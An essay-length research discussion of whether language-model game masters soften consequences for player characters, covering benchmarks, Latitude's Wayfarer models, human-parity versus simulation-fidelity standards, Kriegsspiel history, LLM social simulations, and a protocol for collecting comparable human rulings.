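One successful attempt doesn't show how often human narrators succeed. Even if they succeeded in only 5% of attempts, the first could be a success. The 19 interventions also don't count as 19 independent tests, because the same person handled all of them in one story and each reply shaped the next challenge. That person had also helped design the benchmark and knew exactly what would count as a mistake. An ordinary game master might do worse, or might do just as well on *Iron Man* and badly on some of the other 99 stories.

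The two sessions also differ in pace. The same narrator got through 13 plot steps in 19 turns in one session but only five in 100 turns in the other, because the aim had changed. A study of human rulings would have the same problem if some game masters thought their job was to finish the adventure and others to keep the players talking.

The human and the models weren't ruling on the same actions. The player responds to whatever the narrator has just written, so after the first exchange each narrator rules on different actions. A matched scenario would have to give every narrator the same story so far and the same next player action.

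### How much the player's pressure matters

Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player who followed the story. With the difficult player, 60% of sessions ended with a contradicted fact and 26% with a broken commitment, and a few had both. With the cooperative player, the figures were 56% and 9%. Ma and colleagues conclude that pressure makes the task harder but isn't the only reason for failure.

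The figures per session make the effect of pressure look smaller than it was, because the cooperative sessions lasted about twice as long (46 turns on average instead of 22) and gave the model more chances to slip. Counting per turn changes the picture:

| Failures per 100 turns | Difficult player | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted facts | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Broken commitments | 1.2 | 0.2 |

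By this count, the difficult player more than doubled the rate of contradicted facts and raised the rate of broken commitments about sixfold. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the player was a program, so the exact ratios are weak evidence. But the pattern fits CoC-Seduce, where a spurious reason multiplied the average error rate by nearly five. Any matched scenario probably has to specify how the player asks, since a model that rules fairly on a plain request may not do so when the player argues. The human game masters would need to hear the same argument.

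### Comparisons of players and of language

The remaining comparisons are less relevant. Maisto compared the language of recorded *Critical Role* sessions with that of generated ones, and also sorted the plots of the generated sessions using a scheme devised for folk tales. The eight plots contain eleven struggles, six of them followed immediately by a victory, and none of the 20 kinds of event he found is a defeat or a death. This could indicate softening, or the scheme may simply have no category for defeat, since folk-tale heroes usually win. He didn't sort the human sessions in the same way, so there is no human baseline for the six victories.

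*Human vs. Machine* (2024) has a stronger human comparison group. It compared experts with language models in a wargame about a US-China conflict. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The human and simulated players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that also depended on the model.

However, all of these people and models were players, so the study resembles a test of whether Mara jumps, not of what happens to her if she does. A model could be reckless as a player and lenient as a game master, so its aggressiveness in the wargame is not evidence of whether it softens consequences.

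In the wargame, the models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose changed depending on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or state the team's decision directly. The form of a test question might affect rulings too. A model might kill Mara more often when it has to say in one word whether she survives than when it writes the scene for a player who is fond of her, as it would in a game.

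## A commercial model trained to let players fail

Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, tried to fix softened consequences in AI role-play without waiting for a human baseline. It trained a harsher model called Wayfarer and let anyone download it. The *Wayfarer-12B* listing on Featherless, a hosting service, dates the release to January 2025.

Latitude gives its reasons in the *Wayfarer-12B* model card, a page that documents the released model. The company says players complained "over and over" that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. Latitude agreed that a game needs opposition, including the chance of dying and having to start again. It thinks most models avoid darkness and conflict because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for replies people rate highly.

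The standard for Wayfarer was what players asked for. Its model card mentions no human game masters, rulebook or body of fiction that the model was supposed to match.

Latitude is describing its own product here. The complaints are believable, because a company has little reason to invent dissatisfaction with models it was offering. Its explanation for them is less certain, because it reports no test of it. Wayfarer was built on Mistral's Nemo, a base model that hadn't been trained as an assistant. *Wayfarer-Large-70B-Llama-3.3* describes a larger version built on a model that had, and Latitude advertises that version as brutal too. If the advertising is accurate, the niceness is a default that further training can change, whatever its cause.

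### How Latitude made it harsher

Wayfarer's training had two stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which an existing model learns to reproduce example replies. The first stage used 180,000 examples of instructions and answers in a chat format. The second used an equal mix of text adventures and role-play.

Latitude generated the text adventures by having two language models play together, one as the narrator and the other as the user. Five types of simulated player played each scenario, starting in different places and factions. Neither model had access to the other's underlying logic, so the player could make moves the narrator's output did not anticipate. A playthrough stopped after about 8,000 tokens or when the main character died.

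Wayfarer learned what a fitting consequence looks like from another model's playthroughs, in which no human game master made any rulings. That other model, which isn't named in Wayfarer's model card, must already have been able to write a harsh game, presumably on Latitude's instructions.

The card doesn't describe the five types of player either, although they could matter a lot. If most of them were reckless, the training data would mainly show characters dying after foolish decisions, but if most were careful, Wayfarer may have learned from their characters' deaths that caution doesn't help.

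Latitude's sequel, *Wayfarer-2-12B*, has slower pacing, longer replies and death as "a distinct possibility for all characters", not only the user's. Latitude also changed the training data, combining a new Wayfarer dataset with role-play transcripts balanced for sentiment and a small set of instruction examples.

Making everyone mortal can make the game harsher in some ways and easier in others. Mara has more to lose if her brother can now die, but she may escape more easily if the captain of the watch can die too.

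Longer replies also complicate any comparison between the two versions. Suppose the narrator kills the hero in 2% of its replies. A playthrough of 40 replies ends in death 55% of the time. If the replies become twice as long, the same amount of text takes 20 replies, and the death rate per playthrough falls to 33%.

### What Latitude has published

The training recipe is fairly well documented. It is specific, and Latitude would gain little by misreporting it. The statements about players and results are much vaguer:

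| Latitude's statement | Support it gives |
|---|---|
| Players find modern models too nice | Repeated complaints, with no count |
| Training on human feedback caused this | None |
| Failure in Wayfarer is frequent | No rate |
| Players liked Wayfarer even more than expected | None |
| Many paying users choose it, although it is free | No figure |

The last statement comes from Latitude's help page, *AI Models and their Differences*. The only numbers resembling usage figures are the monthly download counts on Hugging Face. One copy of the original Wayfarer's page shows 15,904 downloads, and one copy of Wayfarer 2's page shows 142. These counts don't reliably measure the models' relative popularity, because they may come from different months and they leave out people who play on AI Dungeon's own site, who don't need to download anything.

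There is some indirect evidence of demand. Latitude says low usage is one of the main reasons it retires a model. It has replaced the first small Wayfarer with the second, but it still offers the large one and has kept building successors, which it probably wouldn't have done if nobody used them.

Demand for a harsher model doesn't measure how soft the old ones were, though. Latitude's model cards and help pages give no death rate from before or after the retraining, and no preference test results. The card for a later model, *Harbinger-24B*, refers to a company blog post for details of its preference data, which may include some results. Otherwise, there appears to be no public measurement of either the original softness or the correction.

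Because Wayfarer is free to download, a researcher could easily fix part of this by running Mara's jump several hundred times on both Wayfarer and Mistral's own assistant version of Nemo. The difference would give a rough idea of how much harsher Latitude's training made the model, but it wouldn't show which of the two was closer to a human game master.

### Hostile worlds and consequences

The help page describes both small Wayfarers as tuned for an "overly pessimistic world", where people generally aren't nice and the environment often hurts the player. This is sales copy, and "overly" is probably meant to attract people who enjoy such worlds. But making the world unpleasant to everybody doesn't necessarily fix the original complaint, which was that bad decisions had no consequences.

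Take the hero who insults the king. With invented figures, the chance that he spends years in the dungeon might be:

| | After an insult | After a polite greeting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human game masters | 30% | 1% | 29 points |
| A lenient model | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| A pessimistic model | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

The pessimistic model jails far more heroes than the lenient one, but politeness affects the outcome no more than it did before. A player who wanted stakes would get plenty of suffering and still have little reason to be polite. Counting severe outcomes alone would make the retraining look successful.

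Nobody has tested whether Wayfarer behaves like this. Its model card includes a sample exchange in which the player peers into the darkness and the narrator replies that a grue, a monster from Zork, has eaten them. The exchange is a joke for people who know the old games, and it is there to show the text format rather than to report a test. It would be a poor ruling, because the player gets no warning and has barely done anything. Latitude's *About Our Free AI Models* also promises that failure is "always possible". Taken literally, that would be stricter than Dungeons & Dragons, where a character can cross an empty room without rolling.

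Latitude has since tried a different approach in a newer game, Voyage. According to GamesBeat, software outside the language model tracks health, possessions, relationships and long-term consequences, and enforces the rules as an impartial game master. If it works as described, a character's wound can't disappear from the story by mistake. But someone still has to decide how dangerous a fall from a roof is, so the software could be consistently lenient or harsh.

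### How a developer would know when to stop

Suppose a developer's old model kills or cripples Mara after 5% of jumps, and players complain. The developer retrains it, the figure rises to 40%, and the complaints stop. Whether that fixed the problem depends on how often human game masters impose such severe outcomes for the same jump. If they do so 40% of the time, the softening gap is now zero. If they do so 60% of the time, the model is still 20 points too soft. If their rate is 20%, the old model was 15 points too soft and the new one is 20 points too harsh, so retraining moved it further from the human rate.

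In all three cases, the developer sees a higher death rate and more positive feedback. A human reference is useful here because complaints can show which way players want a model to change, but are a poor guide to how far, especially if the players who dislike the new version leave.

Latitude's help page hints that Wayfarer goes too far for some players. It explains how to try to stop the model from introducing conflict, by removing the words "dungeon master" from the instructions and adding phrases such as "slice of life" or "nonviolent". It warns that this may not work, because Latitude trained the model exclusively to be challenging. The advice may be for people who usually like Wayfarer but want a quiet evening. Even so, a human game master could normally follow a request to avoid conflict, and a model that can't has the fault described earlier of not responding to genre.

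The later models include both harsher and gentler ones. Latitude's *Hearthfire-24B* is deliberately slow and gentle, and won't start a goblin attack just because the conversation has gone quiet. In its version of the sample exchange, the thing in the darkness is a startled squirrel. According to the card, it may not answer the player's actions with immediate dramatic consequences, and it keeps more of the original model's warmth.

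Latitude then combined the Wayfarer 2 and Hearthfire data to train *Equinox-31B*, which the company calls a middle ground. That description fits the training data better than the model's rulings. If Wayfarer 2 killed Mara after 40% of jumps and Hearthfire after 2%, a model trained on both would not necessarily kill her after about 21%. It might instead learn to rule harshly in a dungeon and gently in a coffee shop, which would be better than averaging the two. Even if its rulings did fall at the midpoint, there is no particular reason to expect them to match a human's.

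### When satisfied players are enough

An obvious reply is that Latitude sells a game and needs players to enjoy it, so if they enjoy dying more often than they would with a human game master, nothing needs correcting.

This is mostly right for AI Dungeon. Players who pick Wayfarer from a menu are choosing a brutal game, much as people choose *Tomb of Horrors*, and those who don't want one can pick Hearthfire. Players can also retry a reply, so they can easily undo an unwelcome death. Human game masters kill characters at a rate that reflects their own circumstances, including friendships and the wish to play again next week, and it isn't obvious that a solitary player should have to accept that rate. It is a separate question whether a model should aim at human rates at all, or at what would really happen in the simulated world.

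The reply works less well when players haven't chosen how harsh the game will be. AI Dungeon's Dynamic Small option switches at random between models that Latitude doesn't disclose. If half the rulings came from a model that kills Mara 38% of the time and half from one that kills her 2% of the time, the average would be 20%, which might match the human rate. But her fate would depend heavily on which model took the turn. Human game masters differ too, but a group normally has the same one all evening and can learn what to expect.

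Satisfaction is also easy to measure badly. Latitude picks the models for its Dynamic options using feedback, engagement and retention, but publishes no figures. Players who hated a harsh model and quit would leave little feedback, though their leaving should lower retention.

Players can also pick replies that conflict with what they say they want. Latitude's *What is “Improve the AI”?* describes an optional setting that occasionally asks players to choose the best of several replies. Suppose Mara's player sees one reply in which she lands safely and another in which she dies. The player might pick the safe landing every time and still find a game without deaths boring, because each choice is about a single jump rather than the whole campaign. A model trained on thousands of such choices could drift back towards the niceness that players complained about.

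This may matter for Harbinger, which Featherless' *Harbinger-24B* (2025) dates to May 2025. After the usual fine-tuning, Latitude trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the replies people preferred and less likely to write the ones they rejected. Latitude says this improved the storytelling while keeping the model unforgiving. That claim may be true, since players could have been choosing mainly on style. Testing the model on the same risky choices before and after that stage would show whether it stayed unforgiving.

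Players also want different things. The help page suggests adding an instruction to one model that bad things will happen to all characters. For another, whose characters contradict the player too often, it suggests telling the model to assume that what the player says is generally true. The second tip would be reasonable in a cosy romance but would ruin a game where Mara's player announces that she has already landed on the other roof. Both tips are sensible customer service, but neither shows how lenient the models were before the instructions were added.

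Player satisfaction is also the wrong standard when the game is supposed to teach something. A person rehearsing an evacuation needs to find out that a route is deadly, even if finding out makes the exercise less enjoyable. And player satisfaction can't support general claims about models. Latitude can reasonably say that its customers wanted more danger, but its claim that models have an inherent "positivity bias" requires a baseline to compare them with, and pleasing customers doesn't show what that baseline is.

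## Should a model match human storytellers or the simulated world?

Latitude asked what its players wanted, and it could please them without deciding what a fair ruling would be. There are two main standards for judging whether a ruling is fair. Under human parity, a model should impose severe outcomes as often as competent human storytellers do. Under simulation fidelity, outcomes should follow from the rules and facts of the simulated world, whatever human storytellers do.

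The softening gap works with either standard. For fidelity, the probability that follows from the world replaces the human one:

**fidelity gap(*k*) = P(outcome ≥ *k* in the simulated world | *s*, *a*) − P(model outcome ≥ *k* | *s*, *a*)**

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print for either standard for AI game masters. Researchers usually adopt one without defending it, as Yu and colleagues did when they checked models against a game's own numbers. The two arguments below are reconstructions rather than published positions.

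### The argument for human parity

1. Role-playing is a human practice, so how harsh a game should be depends on what its participants are trying to do together.
2. Competent game masters understand the practice, and their rulings show what it calls for.
3. A model that runs a game has taken on the same job.
4. So the model should impose severe outcomes about as often as they do.

The second premise is the weakest. A ruling shows what a game master did, but the reasons for it may have little to do with the practice. A game master might spare a character because the player is a friend or because they want to play again next week, and neither reason applies to a model playing with a stranger for twenty minutes.

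Competent game masters also disagree. If an old-school referee kills characters after 40% of risky choices and a more story-minded one after 5%, the average is 22.5%, a rate neither would consider good practice.

A defender of parity can reply that researchers don't have to use the raw average. They could give game masters the same brief, ask them to rule on strangers' characters, and accept any model within the range of their rulings. That answers most of the objection, but it makes the standard much less demanding. If the range is 5% to 40%, a model at 1% is too soft, but parity doesn't establish whether 10% is better than 30%.

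### The argument for simulation fidelity

1. A player who has Mara jump wants to know what would happen if she jumped.
2. Human storytellers' outcomes also reflect kindness, plot and audience, which is partly why television gets survival rates so wrong.
3. So human rates answer a different question from the player's.
4. So the model should go by the rules and facts of the world.

The game designer Ron Edwards comes close to this in his 2004 essay *System Does Matter*. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, quote his description of players who want a "little pocket universe without fudging". But Edwards was describing one of three kinds of player, much as the threefold model does, and didn't claim every game should serve that kind. The first premise is false for players who mainly want a good story.

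Even for players who do want to know what would happen, there may be no answer, because most of an invented world is unspecified. Whether the king jails a hero for an insult depends on the king's temper, the law and who else is in the room, and perhaps nobody has thought about any of these before the hero speaks. A game master could invent a forgiving king on the spot, work out faithfully what such a king would do, and let the hero off. This would soften the consequences while still meeting the fidelity standard.

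One reply is to settle the facts early, as when a simulationist game master picks the right hotel before the search begins. If the established facts don't answer a question, the game master can estimate the odds and roll dice. An old war-game manual quoted in Abre o Jogo's *Notas do primeiro DM* tells the referee to turn a doubtful question into a ratio that takes both sides into account, then roll to decide it. For example, a referee who thinks there is a 40% chance that a king would jail the hero can roll a ten-sided die and jail him on a 4 or less.

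This stops the referee from picking the result he likes, but he still picks the odds. A soft-hearted referee could decide that only one king in twenty would mind. Fidelity to invented people and places therefore depends on somebody's judgement, and the easiest judgement to collect is that of human game masters.

### A fall of 100 feet

A fall looks like an easier case, since there are both real injuries and a written rule to consult.

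In reality, people who fall 100 feet (about 30 metres) nearly always die. *Bodies bounce*, a forensic case report (Bell, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), cites a death rate of just over 50% for falls from the fourth floor onto solid ground, and says that falls from the fifth or sixth floor upwards kill the vast majority of people. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet* (Weckbach, Flierl and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of 287 people in which everyone who fell eight storeys or more died. It also describes a climber who survived a 300-foot fall, hitting rock on the way down, but the fall severed her spinal cord. Even that outcome is level 3 on the severity scale.

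In fifth-edition Dungeons & Dragons, by contrast, a falling creature takes one six-sided die of damage for every 10 feet, up to a maximum of twenty dice, according to 5thSRD's *The Environment*. A fall of 100 feet therefore does between 10 and 60 points of damage, and 35 on average. A tenth-level fighter with 84 hit points would have at least 24 left and stay conscious.

No fall can kill this fighter outright if he starts at full health. Twenty dice do at most 120 points of damage, and instant death would take 168 (84 to bring him to zero and another 84 beyond that).

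A first-level fighter with 12 hit points dies outright on 24 points of damage or more, which ten dice produce 98.4% of the time. So the same fall has these outcomes:

| Source of the ruling | First-level fighter, 12 hit points | Tenth-level fighter, 84 hit points |
|---|---|---|
| Real falls | Almost certainly dies | Almost certainly dies |
| Fifth-edition rules | Dies outright 98.4% of the time | Always survives |
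| A human game master | Could go either way | Could go either way |

A model that lets the experienced fighter get up and carry on follows the rules exactly, even though the result is very unrealistic by the standards of physics. The instruction "be realistic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which world the model should be faithful to.

The rules aren't binding on human game masters either. The publisher's *SA Compendium*, which collects official answers to rules questions, describes the rules as tools for tuning the game to a group's taste. In the EN World thread *D&D 5E (2014) Falling Rules and actually Falling*, a game master describes house rules under which a 100-foot fall does an average of 61 points of damage instead of 35, and reports that players now seriously consider other ways down. The fall still isn't realistic, because that damage would leave our fighter with 23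 hit points.

A sensible default is to match the world the player had reason to believe in when making the choice. If the group plays by the published rules and a player's fighter leaps off a cliff to escape a dragon, the player has probably calculated the fall damage, and suddenly switching to real physics would be unfair. If the game master has said that this is a gritty world where falls kill, the player can't fairly complain when the fighter dies. If nobody has said how falls work and the player has never seen a rulebook, as is common with chatbots, ordinary knowledge about falls is the best guide to what the player expected.

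### Rigid and free Kriegsspiel

Armies argued about a similar question in the nineteenth century. In 1824 the Prussian army endorsed Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a training exercise designed by a junior officer, Georg von Reisswitz. Two teams of officers wrote orders for imaginary troops. An umpire moved pieces representing the troops on an accurate map, rolled dice and looked up the casualties in tables. People later called this version rigid Kriegsspiel because the tables determined most combat results.

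Critics thought the tables got in the way of learning about war. According to *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, on a Naval Postgraduate School website, many players began to exploit the rules to win, and followed the rule book at the expense of tactical realism. In the 1870s Wilhelm Meckel, a Prussian lieutenant, complained that the rules kept umpires from using their expertise and were too inflexible to cover everything that can happen in a battle. The rules were also slow and hard to learn. *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) opens with a general's verdict that "a tedious war game is the grave of interest".

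Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed a remedy in an 1876 book, which the Hoover Institution describes as a case for replacing charts and tables with the umpire's expertise. In this free Kriegsspiel, an experienced officer decided what would happen. The encyclopedia article *Military wargaming* notes that free play depended more heavily than rule-based play on the umpire's competence and impartiality, and that people still debate the merits of the two approaches.

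These two kinds of error have different effects. Suppose a certain ambush would work half the time in a real war, but the table puts it at 30%. Every officer who trains with the table learns to undervalue ambushes, though anyone who notices the mistake can correct it for everybody. Now suppose three free umpires put the chance at 30%, 50% and 70%. They are right on average, but the third one's students will overvalue ambushes, and without a shared table nobody can correct the error for everyone at once.

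A language model without a rulebook is like a free umpire who runs every game, so its errors don't cancel out as they might across many umpires. This is a reason to test it more carefully than any single human umpire, and perhaps to give it tables for deciding outcomes.

Some researchers already combine the two approaches. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, uses a language model as the game master in simulations, and designers can leave it free or limit it with fixed rules. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used Concordia to simulate psychology experiments. The game master turns the characters' free-text actions into outcomes, but a fixed sequence of scenes keeps those outcomes within the experiment's procedure.

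Kriegsspiel also complicates the contrast between matching humans and matching the world. Verdy relied on a human umpire to judge what would happen in a real war because he thought an experienced officer's judgement would be more faithful to it than the tables.

The same group of people could therefore supply a reference for either standard, depending on what they are asked. Asking "What would you rule at your table?" gives a rate for human parity, while asking "What would probably happen to someone who did this?" gives an estimate for simulation fidelity. A mountain rescuer might answer the second question better than a game master. Researchers who mix up the two questions won't know which standard they have measured.

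### Rules at 40%, humans at 10%, a model at 2%

Suppose the rules of a game imply that a certain risky choice ends in a severe outcome 40% of the time. Human game masters impose one 10% of the time, and a model does so 2% of the time. The first row of this table gives the verdicts on that model, and the others show what happens if a developer makes it harsher:

| Model's rate | Human parity (10%) | Simulation fidelity (40%) |
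|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points too soft | 38 points too soft |
| 10% | Matches | 30 points too soft |
| 25% | 15 points too harsh | 15 points too soft |
| 40% | 30 points too harsh | Matches |

At 2%, the choice of standard hardly matters, because the model should be harsher under either one. Between 10% and 40%, the model should become harsher under one standard and softer under the other. A developer who starts with a very soft model can therefore put off the philosophical question of which standard to use until the model passes 10%.

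Companions often rescue dying characters, which could explain the 30-point gap between the death rate under the rules and the rate with human game masters. If the 40% rate assumes that nobody helps, and companions reach three quarters of the dying characters in time, the rate falls to 10% even if game masters follow every rule. The fidelity target for such a group is also 10%, because the companions are part of the situation.

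Before accusing human game masters of softening consequences, a critic should apply the rules to the whole situation, including what everyone else in the scene would do.

The standards also need different amounts of evidence. If the fidelity target is 40%, ten runs without a severe outcome are suspicious, because a faithful model would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. Telling 2% from 10% takes more data. With forty rulings each from the humans and the model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, wider than the 8-point gap. With two hundred each, it falls to about 5 points.

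### How the purpose decides

Vezhnevets and colleagues think the choice between such standards depends on what the user is trying to do. They divide users of systems like Concordia into three groups: Dramatists, who want a good story; Simulationists, who want a model of the real world; and Evaluationists, who want a fair test for comparing AI systems. They argue that one scenario can't serve all three equally well. For example, a game master that changes outcomes to suit the plot may undermine the physical consistency that a Simulationist needs.

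Their paper is about software design and doesn't discuss how often characters should die. But its reasoning extends to how severe consequences should be, and it seems more promising than applying one standard to every use.

When a game is played for entertainment, matching human storytellers who had a similar brief is a reasonable default. People have spent fifty years working out how to make these games fun, and no rulebook covers most of what players try, especially in conversation. A player's preferences can still override the default, as when someone chooses Wayfarer because it is brutal.

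Parity with human storytellers conflicts with following the rules less often than one might expect, because designers make some rules lenient. The 1977 *Basic* rulebook for Dungeons & Dragons tells game masters to avoid traps of the "Zap! You're dead!" variety. A fall into a shallow pit does damage only on a roll of 5 or 6 on a six-sided die, and then at most 6 points. If the damage is one six-sided die, that averages about 1.2 points per fall. A game master or model that applies this rule strictly will be gentle without softening the consequences.

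If a group has agreed to accept dice results as rolled, the model should follow the rules rather than the habits of game masters elsewhere. Matching game masters who fudge rolls would break the agreement.

A model used for professional training should be faithful to the real world. If scaffolders practised working at height with a role-playing model that followed the fifth-edition rules, they would learn that an experienced worker can fall 100 feet and walk away. A model that matched a typical game master might teach them something almost as bad.

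The trainer can still choose how often danger appears. A flight simulator may give a pilot an engine failure every session, although real ones are rare, because the pilot needs the practice. But what follows from the pilot's response has to be accurate. Likewise, of the five steps to a character's death, only the first can be as unrealistic as the trainer likes.

Simulating a death accurately can also end a lesson too soon. In Reisswitz's game, a player whose officer died in battle stopped playing. A trainer could instead tell the scaffolder that the mistake would have been fatal, then restart from just before it. The ruling would still be level 4, and the trainee would get the rest of the lesson.

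Trainees' enthusiasm is poor evidence that any of this works. Rubel warns in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that amateurs and con artists can produce large, expensive war games that look successful but are worthless or misleading. He adds that few people have much incentive to criticise a game after investing heavily in it.

**Research.** Some social scientists use language models to simulate how people behave. The simulated world then consists of people, so the reference is again human data, but it should come from the kind of people under study. A simulation of villagers in a famine, for example, should be compared with data on villagers rather than with a novelist's or game master's idea of how they behave.

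### When simulated people are too nice

Researchers who simulate societies have seen something much like softening. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) examines simulations in which agents share a limited resource, such as a fishery. In experiments with people, a minority consistently doesn't cooperate, but the simulated groups had no such minority in any of the nine conditions.

Leaving an uncooperative minority out of a simulation can reverse its result. Suppose a fishery can support a catch of 120 tonnes a year. A hundred cooperative boats that take one tonne each stay within that limit. If 20 of them take three tonnes instead, the total is 140 tonnes and the stock shrinks. A researcher who simulates only cooperative captains would conclude that the fishery is safe.

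The cause of the excess cooperation is uncertain. *Same Method, Different Task* attributes it to the agents having no real stakes as fishers, but acknowledges that the agents may instead be too similar, a plausible explanation that researchers have barely tested. If so, giving them more varied backgrounds and preferences could bring back the selfish minority. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), which looks for systematic differences between simulated and human group conversations, suggests another possible cause: training that rewards models for preferred replies, which it says reinforces flattery and a positive emotional tone. Latitude blames the same kind of training for its models' niceness, but neither case establishes what caused the excess cooperation.

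A model can match the overall human rate and still differ from humans in individual cases. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated players with human ones in a repeated social dilemma on a network. The simulated groups reached partly similar totals, but the individual agents responded to their neighbours differently from people. Similarly, an AI game master tuned from 2% to 10% could match the human rate while punishing careful characters as often as reckless ones.

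Many published simulations haven't been tested in a way that could detect such problems. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

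Readers can reasonably judge a story by whether it is believable, but that test works badly for fidelity to the simulated world because true outcomes can sound invented. *35 m Vertical Free Fall* describes a 23-year-old who fell from the thirteenth storey of a scaffold, crashed through the roof of a portable toilet and recovered with only mild lasting impairment. In fiction, a reader would probably reject this as lazy writing, yet accept a hero who falls into a river and swims away.

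### Checking simulations against people

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) argue in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should compare simulations with real data from the setting each simulation was built for. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) similarly judges simulated users by what the actual users did instead of by how plausible the simulated ones seem.

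*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good match on past studies isn't enough. It cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, it would report an effect about equally often whether or not people showed one, so its reports would be almost worthless as evidence.

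Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct a larger simulated one. In an invented example of the simplest version, a researcher wants to know what percentage of people would run back into a burning house for a pet. In 1,000 simulated cases, 5% do. The researcher also gives 100 of those cases, chosen at random, to real people. Of the real people, 20% go back, compared with 6% of the simulated people in the same 100 cases. The simulated rate is 14 points too low in those cases, so the researcher adds 14 points to the original 5% and gets a corrected estimate of 19%.

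The correction works only if the 100 cases are representative of the rest, and it saves little effort if the simulated answers predict the human ones poorly. It also depends on people doing in a fire what they say in a study that they would do, which statistics cannot guarantee.

Results can also depend on how the researcher built the simulation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) notes that open-ended simulations involve more choices about memory and communication than simple games do, so there is more to vary when checking whether a finding holds up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes such checks a condition for scientific claims. An AI game master used for research needs them too. If rewording the instructions raises Mara's death rate from 2% to 20%, neither figure is much evidence of how dangerous rooftops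 are.

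## Collecting human transcripts that can be compared with a model's

Whichever standard researchers choose for a model, they will probably need human rulings. Existing recordings are unsuitable because their players made different choices from a model's players, and existing matched studies have no human rulings scored for severity. Collecting new rulings is manageable, since about 32 game masters giving two hours each would be enough to detect a large softening gap.

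### Three ways to collect rulings

Researchers could let people play freely, give every game master a player who follows a script, or cut off a transcript just after a player's action and have humans and models write what happens next.

Free play produces the most natural transcripts. Real players joke, plead and sulk, and the sessions show which dangers a game master chooses to create. But the choices differ from session to session, so a researcher who wants fifty rulings on a rooftop jump may have to read hundreds of sessions that don't include one.

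A scripted player solves part of this problem. A researcher could play Mara in every session and always try to jump to the next roof, then pick the lock on its skylight. If the script opens with the jump, the rulings on it are comparable. After that the sessions diverge, because one game master has put Mara on the roof and another has put her in the street with a broken leg, where she can't reach the skylight.

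The later choices also over-represent gentle game masters. Suppose half of the game masters kill the hero at 50% of risky choices and the other half at 10%, so the death rate at the first choice is 30%. By the third choice, only 25% of the harsh sessions are still running, compared with 81% of the gentle ones. The death rate at that choice is about 19%, although no game master has become more lenient.

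A frozen transcript avoids this, because everyone rules on the same action in the same situation. The main drawback is that there is no live player, so whoever rules that Mara dies doesn't have to face a disappointed player or find them something to do for the rest of the evening.

A transcript may also leave out things the original game master knew. *Tachikuma* (2023), which labelled the dice checks in game logs, had to drop the checks that nobody could predict from the log. In *Call of Cthulhu*, for example, a Keeper may call for a perception check just because the players have entered a particular place. A frozen transcript therefore needs the game master's private notes, such as "the captain of the watch wants the thief alive".

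| | Free play | Scripted player | Frozen transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same player action | Rarely | Yes, while the script still fits | Yes |
| Same situation | No | Only at the first choice | Yes |
| Pressure from a live player | Yes | Some | Only what the text records |
| Dangers the game master creates | Visible | Partly visible | Hidden |
| Comparable rulings | Very few | About one per session | About seven per hour |

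The frozen transcript is the best of the three for measuring the softening gap. A small live test using two additional risky actions can check how much the absence of a live player matters. Half of the game masters rule on the first action in writing and the second in a short live text session, and the other half do the reverse. This gives 32 live rulings to compare with 32 written ones, enough to reveal only a big difference. If game masters who kill heroes in writing nearly always spare them in live play, the rate from written rulings is too harsh a target for a chatbot.

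### One ruling from start to finish

The main study needs twelve short transcripts, each ending in a different risky choice, and two more that end in something routine, such as crossing an empty room. The routine ones would reveal a game master or model that hurts characters whatever they do. People who won't see any rulings should confirm beforehand which choices are risky. The earlier scenes should go well for the hero in some transcripts and badly in others, since recent events may affect the next ruling.

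For each transcript, an online form takes the game master through these steps:

1. Read the genre statement, the rules summary, the private notes and the transcript.
2. Declare whether the action needs a roll. If it does, give the target and say what failure would mean.
3. See the result of a die that the researchers rolled in advance.
4. Write a reply to the player in 80 to 150 words.
5. If the reply only warns the player or leaves the danger unresolved, receive the answer "I carry on" and write another. This can happen twice, and the third reply has to settle the matter.
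6. With the replies locked, say what condition the hero will be in a month later if nothing unusual happens.

The model gets the same texts and goes through the same steps.

Declaring the target before seeing the die stops people from choosing a target to fit the roll. It also means the form records some fudging, such as when a game master says that Mara needs a 12, the die shows 7, and she lands safely anyway. People may fudge less when they are being recorded, so the rate measured this way would be a minimum.

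The last step separates level 2 from level 3 on the severity scale, since a reply such as "You hear a crack as you land" could fit either. The question comes after the reply because asking it earlier might prompt people to invent a lasting injury.

These steps give a rate for human parity. To assess simulation fidelity, once all the rulings have been made, the same people can estimate what would probably happen to someone who tried each action.

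### What has to be equal

| Condition | What everyone gets | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text only | A human's tone of voice warns the player, and the model has no equivalent |
| Rules | The same two-page summary | One side uses fall damage and the other uses real physics |
| Dice | One pre-rolled result, given to one human and one model run | One side has worse luck |
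| Genre | The same statement of genre, and whether characters can die | One side thinks it is running a comedy |
| Length | 80 to 150 words per reply | A longer reply has more room for a rescue |
| The player | "An adult you haven't met, who has played a few times" | The human pictures a friend, or the model uses stored details about a user |

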